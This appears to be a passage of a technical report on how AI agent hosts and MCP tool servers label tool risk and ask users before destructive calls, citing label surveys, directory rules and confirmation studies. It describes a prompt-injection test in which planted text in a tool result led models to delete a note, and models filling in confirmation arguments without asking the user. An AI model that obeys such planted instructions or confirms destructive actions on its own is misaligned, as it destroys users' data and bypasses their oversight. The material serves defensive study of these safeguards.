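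The HTTP method is little help in spotting these fetches. Some websites use POST for searches to keep private terms out of the address, so a host that sorted requests by method would treat those searches as writes. Automatically approving every safe method would be a more serious error, because it would let private data out. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a proposal from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes a method that is safe and idempotent but carries its input in the request body. This keeps search terms out of the address, but the website still receives them.

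The origin of the address is a better guide. Fetching an address the user typed reveals little to the website that the user did not choose to reveal, but an address the model composed may contain anything the model has processed so far. Reading private data therefore makes later calls riskier, even though it changes no records. For example, once the assistant has opened a bank statement, a fetch from an unfamiliar site can disclose the balance. A host that classifies each call in isolation will overlook this risk, just as Android's protection levels don't account for the combined risk of an app with access to both contacts and the internet.

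### Labels, credentials and allowlists

Designers have three common ways to back up the claim that a tool only reads.

| Remedy | Who enforces it | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only label | Nobody | Nothing beyond the author's word | Mistaken and dishonest labels |
| Read-only credential or database role | The system that holds the data | Calls made with it cannot change the data it covers | Disclosure, cost, heavy load and changes in other systems |
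| Allowlist of destinations | The host or a network filter | Requests reach only the listed sites | Changes at those sites, and leaks through them |

MCP's `readOnlyHint` field labels a tool as read-only, and HTTP's GET method in effect does the same for a web request. Such labels are easy to add and help a host sort accurately labeled tools, but 37signals' delete links also used GET, which is meant only for reading.

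A tool logs in with a credential, which is a key or password, and the account's database role sets its permissions. If the role only permits reading, the database rejects a deletion however the tool is labeled and whatever justification the model generates. The accelerator could delete pages because its requests carried the user's full rights, and the same requests would have failed with a read-only login. Administrators still have to check what the account can reach indirectly, since some stored functions run with more rights than the account that calls them.

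A read-only login stops an agent from changing the data, but the agent can still copy every customer record into its next message or run a query that slows the database for everyone else. Time and spending limits help with the load, but they don't prevent disclosure.

An allowlist limits disclosure by restricting where requests can go. RFC 9110 similarly recommends that proxies, programs that pass web traffic along, should restrict the direct connections they open for users to known ports or a list of safe targets, partly so that nobody can use them to relay spam. If an allowlist includes a site where anyone can publish, such as a public code repository, an agent can still reveal data there. Allowlists are also better suited to an assistant that checks three suppliers' prices, which needs only three entries, than to one that researches unfamiliar companies and needs access to most of the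 web.

The office assistant could combine the last two remedies. Its mail search would use a credential that cannot alter the mailbox, so its 120 searches a day could run without prompts and without marking anything as read. The record-editing tool would use a separate credential with write permission, which the search tool would never hold. If the assistant also had a tool for fetching web pages, the host could allow fetches from listed sites. It could treat all other fetches as communication, and show the user the full address and ask before making them.

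## Risk labels written by tool authors in the Model Context Protocol

Since its March 2025 revision, the MCP specification has let tool authors set four labels on a tool: read-only, destructive, idempotent and open-world. Each label can be true, false or left out. For each label, the table gives the value a host should assume when it is missing and the uses that the maintainers suggested on the Model Context Protocol blog in 2026.

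| Label | Value if missing | Meaning of "true" | What a host can do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | False | The tool does not modify its environment | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | True | The tool's changes may do more than add something | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | False | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | Retry after a failure |
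| `openWorldHint` | True | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties | Check the result for untrusted content |

`destructiveHint` applies only to tools that are not read-only. The defaults describe the worst case, so a host should assume that an unlabelled tool can change and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

### Matching four labels to five classes

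The protocol has labels for reading and destroying, and writing is inferred when neither applies. Communicating and transacting have no label of their own. The next table labels one example from each consequence class using the protocol's wording, in which "destructive" means the opposite of "additive".

| Class | Example | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
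| Read | Search the user's mail | True | Not applicable | False |
| Write | Create a calendar entry | False | False | False |
| Communicate | Email a customer | False | False | True |
| Transact | Pay an invoice | False | False | True |
| Destroy | Delete a folder | False | True | False |

Emailing a customer and paying an invoice get the same labels, since each adds something (a message or a payment) and involves an outside party. A host that relied on these labels could not apply different rules to payments and emails.

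`openWorldHint` does not reliably identify communication either. A message to a colleague in the company's own chat system reaches another person, even though the system is closed. A tool that fetches web pages would be both read-only and open-world, so a host that skipped the dialog for every read-only tool would allow the web-address leak described in the previous section. The value "false" for mail search is also debatable, because strangers wrote many of the messages in the user's mailbox.

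People who use the labels also define them differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a tool as destructive if its actions are irreversible. OpenAI and Anthropic both run directories of MCP tools and have written their own definitions, OpenAI in its *Plugin guidelines* and Anthropic in its review criteria. Two tools from the office assistant show how much the definitions differ.

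| Source | When a tool is destructive | Edit a customer record | Send an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | It does more than add something | Yes, if it overwrites the old entry | No |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Its actions are irreversible | No, if someone can restore the old entry | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its effects may be destructive or irreversible, including overwriting and irreversible sends | Yes | Yes |
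| Anthropic | It modifies or deletes data | Yes | Unclear |

OpenAI adds that being able to undo an action does not by itself justify a "false" label. Labeling such actions destructive can lead to more approval prompts. In the tiered design from the first section, the assistant edited 40 records a day without asking and showed 40 prompts for other calls. If the editing tool carried a destructive label and the host asked before every destructive call, the daily total would rise to 80 prompts.

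The meaning of `openWorldHint` is just as unsettled. The sales software company Outreach sets it to true for all its tools because they contact Outreach's own servers (*Tool Annotations*). OpenAI would allow "false" for a tool confined to a private account, even on a remote server. If every tool that uses a network counts as open-world, the label no longer distinguishes tools that reach only a company's own records from tools that reach the public web.

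In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a developer asked about a tool that produced a checkout link. A reply recommended labelling it read-only, non-destructive and open-world. These labels may well be accurate, since the tool only retrieves a link and the purchase happens later on another page. But a host could not tell from them that the tool leads to a payment.

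### Who should declare what a tool does

In MCP, the person who writes a tool also writes its risk label, whereas Google decided how risky each Android permission was. Having the author write the label makes sense because only someone who knows the code can tell whether "edit record" keeps the old version or overwrites it. But authors make mistakes, and a dishonest one can label a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files. Even an honest author has some motive to understate the risk, since a tool that triggers fewer dialogs is more pleasant to use.

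The host's developer and the organisation deploying the agent know whether the customer records include bank details, which addresses belong to the company and what other tools the agent has. But they often cannot see the server's code, and on a remote server the code can change without their knowledge.

The protocol's contributors argued about this while reviewing the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. They compromised on the current rule, which tells clients to distrust these hints unless they trust the server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. The documentation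 for MCP's Java toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position. It says clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on annotations from untrusted servers.

A host that follows the cautious defaults already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive and open-world, so its behaviour doesn't change when an author sets those labels to true. Only values that differ from the defaults change its behaviour, and each of them relaxes a precaution. For example, `readOnlyHint: true` can remove a dialog, and `destructiveHint: false` can remove a warning. The host therefore has to trust the author in exactly the cases where a false label would do harm.

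The specification does not define what makes a server trusted. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe their labels, because it can check the code and discipline the author, but someone who installs an unknown server from the internet has no such reason. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most clients trust an installed server in either case. The decision therefore falls to the user, who may know less about the code than anyone else involved.

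Even an accurate label protects a user only if it causes the host to ask for confirmation, as *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) notes. A post on the MCP Blog (2026) describes a deadlock in which tool authors leave out labels because most clients ignore them, and client developers don't build features around labels because most servers lack them. According to MCP's maintainers, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while businesses want more labels than the protocol offers. The closest thing in use to filtering tools by label is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on.

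### What the OpenAI and Anthropic directories require

A directory can refuse to list a tool whose label is missing or wrong, but the protocol cannot. OpenAI requires authors to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` explicitly for every tool. It does not require `idempotentHint`, but it asks authors to make tools safe to retry or to say when a retry may repeat an effect.

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists mismatches between a tool's labels and its behaviour as a common reason for rejection. A tool counts as destructive if it can cause an irreversible outcome in any of its modes, through a default setting or as an indirect side effect. Tools that "write logs" cannot be labelled read-only. Taken literally, this would disqualify almost every tool, since most servers keep a log. OpenAI presumably means tools whose job is to write log entries, but a tool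 author could reasonably conclude that even an ordinary search tool does not qualify as read-only.

An earlier version of OpenAI's rules required authors to justify each label in detail. The current guidelines don't require justifications, though the review requirements still refer to them. Authors can appeal if an automated check flags a label. They must still supply test material for a server, including five cases in which the tools should work and three in which the tools should refuse or do nothing.

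After publication, OpenAI scans each server daily, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old description and labels until the new ones pass. However, OpenAI stores only the tool definitions, and calls go to the author's live server, where new code takes effect before any scan. An author could therefore change a tool from searching records to deleting them without changing its description or read-only label, and a comparison of definitions would find no difference.

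Anthropic requires a title and whichever of `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` applies. Claude can run tools labeled read-only without asking for confirmation on each call, but it always prompts for tools labeled destructive. The developer portal groups tools as read-only or write according to their labels, and Anthropic asks authors to confirm that they have run every tool themselves. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* lists missing annotations as the most common problem with submissions, responsible for 30% of rejections. That figure doesn't measure how many labels were false.

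By default, Anthropic scans a submission automatically and lists it as a "Community" connector. It may select highly useful connectors for a slower "Verified" review, in which people test each tool. A connector's tools run the same way in both categories, so a read-only label that no human reviewer has tested can be enough to let a tool run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Software Directory Policy* provides for initial and ongoing reviews, so a false label may be found later, possibly after someone has relied on it.

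Both companies also make the labels more informative by limiting which tools authors may submit. Anthropic rejects any tool that accepts both safe HTTP methods such as GET and unsafe ones such as DELETE, even if the tool's description explains the difference. The author has to provide separate tools for reading and writing, and preferably separate ones for creating, updating and deleting. OpenAI similarly bars general-purpose tools that run operations the author has not listed individually. These rules keep out of the directories many composite tools whose single label would have to cover both a search and a deletion. Anthropic's rule still depends on the website behind the tool using HTTP methods properly, and 37signals' delete links did not.

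Neither directory accepts tools that transfer money, so the lack of a label for transactions matters less there than in the open registry of MCP servers. Both directories do allow tools that send messages. OpenAI expands the meaning of "destructive" to include sending messages, so an email produces a warning, but the host still cannot tell an email from a deletion by that label alone.

### How many tools have labels

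Three studies counted labels in 2026, with very different results. The largest is *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), which is mainly about inconsistent results when agents combine several tools. Trofimov and Novikov requested a tool list from every remote server in the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026, without calling any tools. They received listings for 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers, while another 4,318 servers failed to connect. They left out servers that run only on the user's own computer, because listing those tools would have meant executing the code.

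Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied part of the population that Trofimov and Novikov excluded. He randomly selected 400 locally run servers published through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript software, and tried once to start each server without repairing it or supplying login details. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) made the third count in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked the results by popularity and screened them by hand until they had 100 servers. These servers had 1,856 tools, of which 325 had annotations.

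| Sample | Tools | Share without annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, all reachable remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar, random local servers that started | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 82.5% |

A single publisher accounts for much of the difference. It runs 1,274 of the servers in the largest sample and supplies 45.0% of the tools, and it sets every label on all of them. Without it, the share of unlabelled tools rises from about a quarter to nearly half. Tool counts are therefore a misleading measure of what authors do, because one author's template can outweigh thousands of individual decisions.

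Whether a server is remote or local probably matters too. Both company directories require labels and mainly list remote servers, so developers of remote servers have a reason to label their tools that developers of local servers often lack. This could explain some of the remaining gap between the first two studies, though neither tested it. Afsar also found that developers labelled either all of a server's tools or none of them. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had no labels.

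Selecting servers by popularity has a less obvious effect. In Afsar's hand-picked set, which included reference servers and popular community servers, 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, a smaller share than in his random sample. He concluded that choosing well-known servers makes labelling look more common than it is. Yet the popular projects in Shi and colleagues' sample had the fewest labels of all. This may be because they collected their tools earlier, possibly months before the other two studies, since they searched for vulnerabilities in February 2026. Popular projects may also be older, with tools written before the labels existed. Afsar's hand-picked set was also small, with only 16 working servers.

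Counting labels also overstates how much information they give a host. Trofimov and Novikov found `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but most of these were also marked read-only, which made `destructiveHint` meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1% were labeled destructive. Excluding the largest publisher barely changes these two figures, to 11.7% and 3.2%.

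More than the 3.1% of tools labelled destructive may be able to destroy something, because another 26.0% had no labels. A host that follows the defaults has to treat unlabelled tools as destructive, so it would warn users about at least 29% of the tools, most of them unlabelled. If many of the unlabelled tools only read data, the warnings would add to approval fatigue without protecting anyone. A host that ignored the defaults would avoid this, but it would miss any unlabelled tool that deletes things.

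None of the three counts measured whether the labels were accurate. They also weighted every tool equally, no matter how often agents call it, so they don't show what share of actual calls has a useful label.

### Proposals for new labels and checks before a call

In March 2026 the maintainers listed five open proposals for additional annotations or related features. An interest group led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI adopted a charter on 20 April to consider such proposals together. The charter listed four draft proposals for discussion. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification.

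The proposal on trust and sensitivity, SEP-1913, came from GitHub and OpenAI staff who had found gaps while running MCP in production. Under the four existing labels, a search of medical records looks as harmless as a search of train times because both only read data. Sensitivity labels would distinguish them. The MCP Blog describes one possible label, `sensitiveHint`, for tools that access or return credentials, personal information or financial records. A host could use it to ask the user before the first such read, as Android does before an app opens the user's contacts.

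SEP-1862 would add a check before a call to label it based on its arguments. Existing labels apply to a tool whatever the arguments, so an author who combines viewing and deleting files in one tool has to label both as destructive. With a label for each call, a client could let viewing through and warn only about deletion. This would still require trusting the server, because it would classify its own calls, and a dishonest author could make it report a destructive call as harmless.

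A broader proposal, SEP-1984, would add labels for governance and the user interface. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft, saying he could not see how the new annotations would change a client's behavior. The fourth draft, SEP-2417, concerns model preferences and has little to do with approval. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol group still listed both as drafts. The group is also considering whether to label a tool's responses, which would let a server mark one returned document as private and another as public.

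Tool authors can already add labels that the specification doesn't define, using custom fields in a part of the MCP tool description called `_meta`. A company that runs both the server and the host could add its own "moves money" field there and require approval whenever it is true. Other companies' hosts would ignore the field because they would have no code to interpret it. The MCP maintainers recommend testing an idea this way before proposing it as a standard.

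The maintainers also suggest asking whether a proposed label is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. A contract is a guarantee, so another part of the system, such as the login permissions or the environment where the tool runs, has to enforce it. The maintainers regard a label that is useful only when true as a request for a contract, which does not belong among the annotations.

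By that standard, `readOnlyHint` fits awkwardly among the original four. Its main use is to let a host skip a confirmation, and the maintainers accept that this makes sense only if the host trusts the label. Even with some errors, the label may prevent many needless prompts across thousands of tools, but it does not protect a user from a mislabelled tool that deletes files. The read-only credential described in the previous section can guarantee that protection.

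## Whether a person is asked before a destructive call

A tool that deletes things can't work with read-only credentials, so the remaining safeguard is to ask someone first. The host can prompt the user, or the server can ask through the host by elicitation. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Junwei Yao and four co-authors measured how often either happens.

One example is a database server in the official MCP registry with a tool that deletes an entire database. The tool asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but if the host can't relay the question, it deletes the database anyway. By default, Cline, a coding agent, and LibreChat, a chat application, neither relay such questions nor prompt before a call. With those defaults, a call from either application can delete the database without the user being asked, even though the server's author wrote a confirmation step.

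Since its first version in November 2024, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has recommended that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it has not required any particular way of asking. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires a host to declare that it can relay questions, and a server to handle cases where the host fails to do so. It does not specify whether handling such a case means going ahead with the call or refusing it.

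### Five levels of confirmation

Yao and colleagues call a tool destructive if any call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This is much wider than MCP's definition, under which sending an email counts as an addition and so isn't destructive. They sort destructive tools by what the server does before it acts.

| Level | What the server does by default | If the host can't relay a question |
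|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | The call runs |
| T1 | Labels the tool destructive but never asks | The call runs |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | The call runs once the model supplies it |
| T3 | Asks the user through elicitation | The call runs |
| T4 | Requires an answer from a person | The server refuses, unless it can ask another way, such as on an approval web page |

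A T2 tool typically has an argument such as `confirm` and refuses to act until the model sets it to true. This may catch a slip, but a model that has misread its task or followed a planted instruction can set the argument as easily as it made the call. T2 also includes servers that ask a person when they can and otherwise accept the model's confirmation. cappylab documents one that can ask the user during the call if the host supports elicitation, and otherwise falls back to a `__confirm` argument.

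The researchers coded each tool by its default behavior, so a confirmation step that an operator has to switch on counted as absent. Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* describes such a step for the company's database server. The operator lists the tools that need confirmation, and the list is empty by default. Even a listed tool runs without confirmation if the host doesn't support elicitation. If an operator lists the tool for deleting documents, the model can still delete them through the general query tool without confirmation, because the setting applies to tools rather than effects.

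### Sampling a thousand repositories

The official registry linked to 29,242 GitHub repositories. Of these, 17,554 were public, neither archived nor copied from another project, and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. Yao and colleagues selected the 200 with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and 800 at random from the rest, then read the code without running it.

A rule-based program, the extractor, found 16,711 tools in these repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. It looked for verbs such as "delete" or "send" in tool names, destructive labels, descriptions of an action as permanent, and code that asked for confirmation. The researchers set aside 100 tools used to develop the extractor, then sampled 366 of the flagged tools. They sampled the rare levels at a higher rate because a random sample would have contained almost no tools that ask a person.

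The results therefore need weighting. Each of the 800 random repositories represents about 22 in the registry, while each of the top 200 represents only itself. Each studied tool also represents similar flagged tools that the researchers did not study. For example, they studied 71 of the 404 tools from the random repositories that the extractor provisionally put at T0, so each counts as about 123 tools. A studied tool at the same level from the top 200 counts as seven. The estimates mostly describe ordinary servers in the registry, many of which may have few users.

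Two language models from different companies, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, labelled each tool independently with access to its code. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases and on its level in 95%. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the code to settle disagreements. The final labels identified 269 destructive tools.

Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. The level they agreed on matched the models' level for 58 tools. They were sure whether a tool was destructive in 56 cases, and matched the models in 51 of those. In the other five, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. At that rate, about 12% of the tools counted as destructive would not be destructive. The researchers also tested the models on cases with known levels, which they made by rewriting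 the confirmation code of 20 real tools and writing 30 artificial servers. Both models got every level right.

### Nine in ten destructive tools never ask

The extractor missed most of the destructive tools. In 40 of the repositories, the researchers had the two labelling models list every tool, and found 319 destructive ones. The extractor had flagged only 54 of these, leaving 83% unflagged. It had failed to find about half of the missed tools at all, often because the code generated them from a table or registered them through another framework. It had found the rest but detected no sign that they were destructive. All the missed tools were at T0, T1 or T2, so a call to any of them could run without an answer from a person.

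After adding the missed tools, Yao and colleagues estimated that 90% of destructive tools had no server-side confirmation, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%. About 70% had neither a confirmation step nor a destructive label, and 20% had only the label. In another 8.9%, the model could supply the confirmation. Only 0.5% required an answer from a person before acting.

The correction has a large effect, since T2 tools made up 28% of the destructive tools the extractor had flagged. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on 40 repositories, though leaving out any single repository with missed tools keeps the estimate between 87% and 91%. The split between unlabelled and labelled tools is much less certain, with an interval of 43% to 88% for the unlabelled share.

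Elicitation was rare enough for the researchers to read every case. Of the 1,000 repositories, 36 mentioned it, and 19 had tools, 168 in total, that used it by default before a destructive action.

| When the host can't relay the question | Tools |
|---|---|
| The tool accepts a confirmation from the model | 100 |
| The tool goes ahead | 30 |
| The tool refuses | 38 |

Even among authors whose tools ask for confirmation, most let the action run when asking failed. Some had a reason, such as avoiding duplicate prompts. The developer of an MCP server for QGIS (2026), a mapping program, switched off the server's own confirmation because both the host and the server were prompting users. According to the project's notes, hosts already check destructive calls. Some do, but the server cannot detect whether its host has asked anyone.

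When a server can't ask the user for approval, it can also use a call's consequence class to decide whether to allow it. Harness's *Approvals and safety* describes a server for managing software releases that asks before creating, updating, running or deleting anything. On hosts without elicitation, it allows creating, updating and running but blocks deletion. This protects data better than allowing every call and is less disruptive than refusing them all, but running the wrong release process could do as much damage as a deletion.

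### Most hosts don't ask either

Yao and colleagues chose 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 were software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent read each host's code to trace what happens to an ordinary MCP call after a fresh installation. A second agent from another company repeated the work for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

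| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Prompt the user | 7 |
| Decide from the tool's labels | 1 |
| Let a language model decide | 1 |
| No approval step | 32 |

The seven that prompt the user include VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, though VS Code skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. The 32 without an approval step are 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 development kits. Six of the 32 show the user any question the server sends, but the other 26 lack even that safeguard by default.

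Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, was the only host that used the labels to decide whether to ask for approval. It skips the prompt if a tool is labelled read-only and not destructive, or if it is labelled non-destructive and closed to the outside world. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a destructive label always triggers a request for approval, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. A destructive label made no difference on any other host except Qwen Code, which by default leaves the decision to a model.

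The development kits' lack of an approval step is partly deliberate, since their makers expect the programmer to add one. Seven of the 16 offer an approval option that is off by default, and five more let the programmer insert a check before each call. Adding a check can be awkward if the software wasn't built for it. *Vetoable AgentToolPreExecuteEvent and annotation-driven pre-tool confirmation via elicitation*, a proposal for the web publishing system Drupal, notes that Drupal's agent software announces each tool call just before running it but gives other code no way to stop it. It proposes letting other code stop the call and basing the confirmation prompts on MCP's labels.

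*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,714 applications and found that 37.2% contained code that holds each call until the user allows or denies it. Lists of permitted tools were about twice as common, at 77.2%. These lists limit what an agent can call, but they don't make anyone review what a permitted deletion tool deletes. In the smaller study, eight of the 25 applications (32%) had a rule-based approval step switched on by default. The 37.2% figure isn't directly comparable, because it can include applications whose approval step is normally off.

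### Test runs with a note-deleting tool

To check their reading of the code, Yao and colleagues built a small server that deletes notes and asked agents on seven hosts to delete one. When the tool had only a destructive label, the coding agent opencode and four development kits deleted the note without asking the user first. The coding agents Codex CLI and Crush showed a dialog first, and cancelling it stopped the call.

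With no user present, Codex refused the call because nobody could approve it, whereas Crush approves calls automatically in such runs. A host that asks for approval therefore protects unattended runs only if its developer has also decided what should happen when nobody answers.

The researchers then tested prompt injection by having a read-only tool include in its result an instruction to delete a second note. They ran five low-cost models on the four development kits. Four models carried out the unwanted deletion in 479 of 960 runs, ranging from 10 to 215 of 240 runs per model. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did so in 240 runs. The choice of kit made little difference. These counts show that the missing approval prompt has consequences, but they do not measure how often stronger models would obey such an instruction.

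The runs also showed that a confirmation supplied by the model gives little protection. With the destructive label alone, all 180 attempted deletions of the second note succeeded. When the server also required a confirmation argument that the planted text did not mention, models supplied it themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts. DeepSeek's model had resisted every injection, but when deleting the note the user had asked it to delete, it included the confirmation in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user.

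### Combining tools with hosts

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen under default settings, because neither half of the study alone shows how often a person would see a destructive call.

| Outcome | 25 applications | All 41 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The host prompts | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| The server asks through elicitation | 2.0% | 1.5% |
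| The server asks another way | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| A language model decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| The call runs with no approval step | 60.7% | 74.9% |

The last row is close to the share of hosts without an approval step (64% of applications and 78% of all hosts) because servers contribute so little. The result therefore depends on which hosts the researchers included. They weighted each host equally, so an obscure chat program counts as much as VS Code. When they added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, the figure for applications fell to 47.5%. They classified those products from documentation because they could not read the code. Without data on how many people use each host, neither figure shows what share of real destructive calls go unapproved.

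### How much a different default would help

The researchers also recalculated the results for applications under three changes.

| Default | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs where the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
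| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Refusals here include calls the user had already approved in the host's own prompt, so the first figure is slightly higher than in the previous table.

If every host supported elicitation, little would change, because so few servers use it. If every server refused to act without an answer, the gap would close completely, but most host-server pairs would be unusable. Across all 41 hosts, in 14.4% of pairs the server would refuse even after the user had approved the host's prompt, because it cannot detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain a person's approval, so that a server would refuse only when nobody had been asked.

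Prompting for everything not labelled safe works far better, and it follows MCP's default of treating an unlabelled tool as destructive. However, the user would also be asked in 82.6% of pairs involving tools that looked destructive to the extractor but were harmless. This percentage counts pairs rather than calls, so it doesn't show how many extra prompts a user would see in a day. The Android research and Anthropic's tests both suggest that people read prompts less carefully as they become routine, which would offset some of the gain.

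The 5.4% that would still run unapproved are destructive tools that their authors labelled read-only or non-destructive. Including the tools that the extractor failed to flag raises this to at least 10.6% across all hosts. Some of these labels may be correct under MCP's definition, which, unlike the researchers', doesn't count sending email as destructive. The remaining gap could even grow if more authors labelled their tools accurately.

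Suppose the office assistant that makes 200 calls a day uses tools with accurate MCP labels, and record editing is labelled destructive because it overwrites old entries. A host that prompts unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive would show 56 prompts, for 40 edits, two folder deletions and 14 shell commands. It would send 20 emails and pay four invoices without asking. Codex's rule would also prompt for those 24 calls, because email and payment tools reach the outside world, for a total of 80 prompts. The researchers' stricter alternative, which skips the prompt only for read-only tools, gives the same total here.

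### Users' settings and newer defaults

Many users change the defaults. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An organisation can also add prompts by switching on the approval option in its development kit. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes settings that let administrators allow, require approval for or deny each tool, with tools sorted into read, write and delete. Denied tools are hidden from the agent, so it can't try to call them.

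Some companies also have a model review calls in place of a person. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic mode, which works this way, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps on those plans would follow. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI offers a similar optional reviewer for Codex. It reviews only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, and if the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

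Yao and colleagues measured whether a person had to decide, without assessing whether the decision was good. By that measure, automatic review is worse than asking a person. In Anthropic's own test, however, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while paid testers had caught only a small share of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

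## Inferring what tools do from behaviour, code and documentation

A host can ask for approval before destructive calls only if it can identify which tools are destructive. Many tool authors don't label their tools, and a host has no sure way to check the labels that others supply. Instead of relying on labels, an organisation can run a tool and see what changes, read its code, or have a language model classify it from its documentation.

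### Comparing the state before and after a call

*CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) ran 128 functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of how well models call tools. The functions belong to eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account, a travel agency and a car. Their documentation covers arguments and return values, but none of the descriptions indicates that a call deletes, sends or pays.

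The procedure for each function has five steps:

1. Put the simulator in a known state and record that state, including hidden values such as the current folder.
2. Run the function and record the state again.
3. Compare the two records. If any successful call changed the state, the function is a write. Otherwise it is a read.
4. Make the same call again. If the repeat never changes anything, the write is idempotent.
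5. List the parts of the state that changed, which Kovalenko and Redchych call the footprint.

The comparison excludes a few items, such as the clock and the random number generator, because changes in them are not evidence of what the function does.

The command `rm` deletes files. If the current folder contains `draft.txt` and `budget.txt`, running `rm draft.txt` leaves only `budget.txt`. This changes the folder's contents, so `rm` is a write and the contents are its footprint. Because the change removes an entry, `rm` is also a candidate for the destructive label. Running `rm draft.txt` a second time returns an error and changes nothing, so the write is idempotent.

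The calls came from three sources. The leaderboard supplies 800 reference solutions to its tasks, but these use only 81 of the 128 functions. Kovalenko and Redchych added 4,388 logged conversations with six language models, whose mistakes provided examples of failed calls. They also called each function from a range of sampled states until it had succeeded 20 times. In total, 79 functions were reads and 49 were writes, and 16 of the writes were not idempotent. Some of these classifications are hard to guess from a function's name.

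| Call | First time | Second time | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` | Deletes a file | Fails without changing anything | Yes |
| `cancel_order` | Cancels a share order | Fails without changing anything | Yes |
| `cp` | Copies a file | Changes the state again | No |
| `cd ..` | Moves up one folder | Moves up another folder | No |

A "write" verdict is firm because the comparison recorded a change, but a "read" verdict means only that no test produced one. If a function changed something in one call out of ten, 20 random calls would miss it about 12% of the time. If it did so in one call out of a hundred, they would miss it 82% of the time. Kovalenko and Redchych classified one weather function as a read because 82 calls had changed nothing, but all 82 had failed because the function always returns an error.

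The comparison also can't detect an effect that the simulator doesn't model. In this simulator, placing a share order doesn't reduce the account's balance, and contacting customer support changes nothing, although a real message would reach a person. A host that relied only on the comparison would let an agent contact support as freely as it searched for flights.

### Where inference stops

Comparing states can show that a file's contents changed, but not whether anyone will object. Kovalenko and Redchych again count a write as destructive if it deletes something, affects other people or moves money, and here they add physical actions and overwriting data. They looked for three signs in the recorded changes: a missing entry, a changed balance, and a new entry in another person's inbox, timeline or thread. They used these signs only to find candidates. The two researchers and two language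 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, then labelled the functions without seeing one another's answers.

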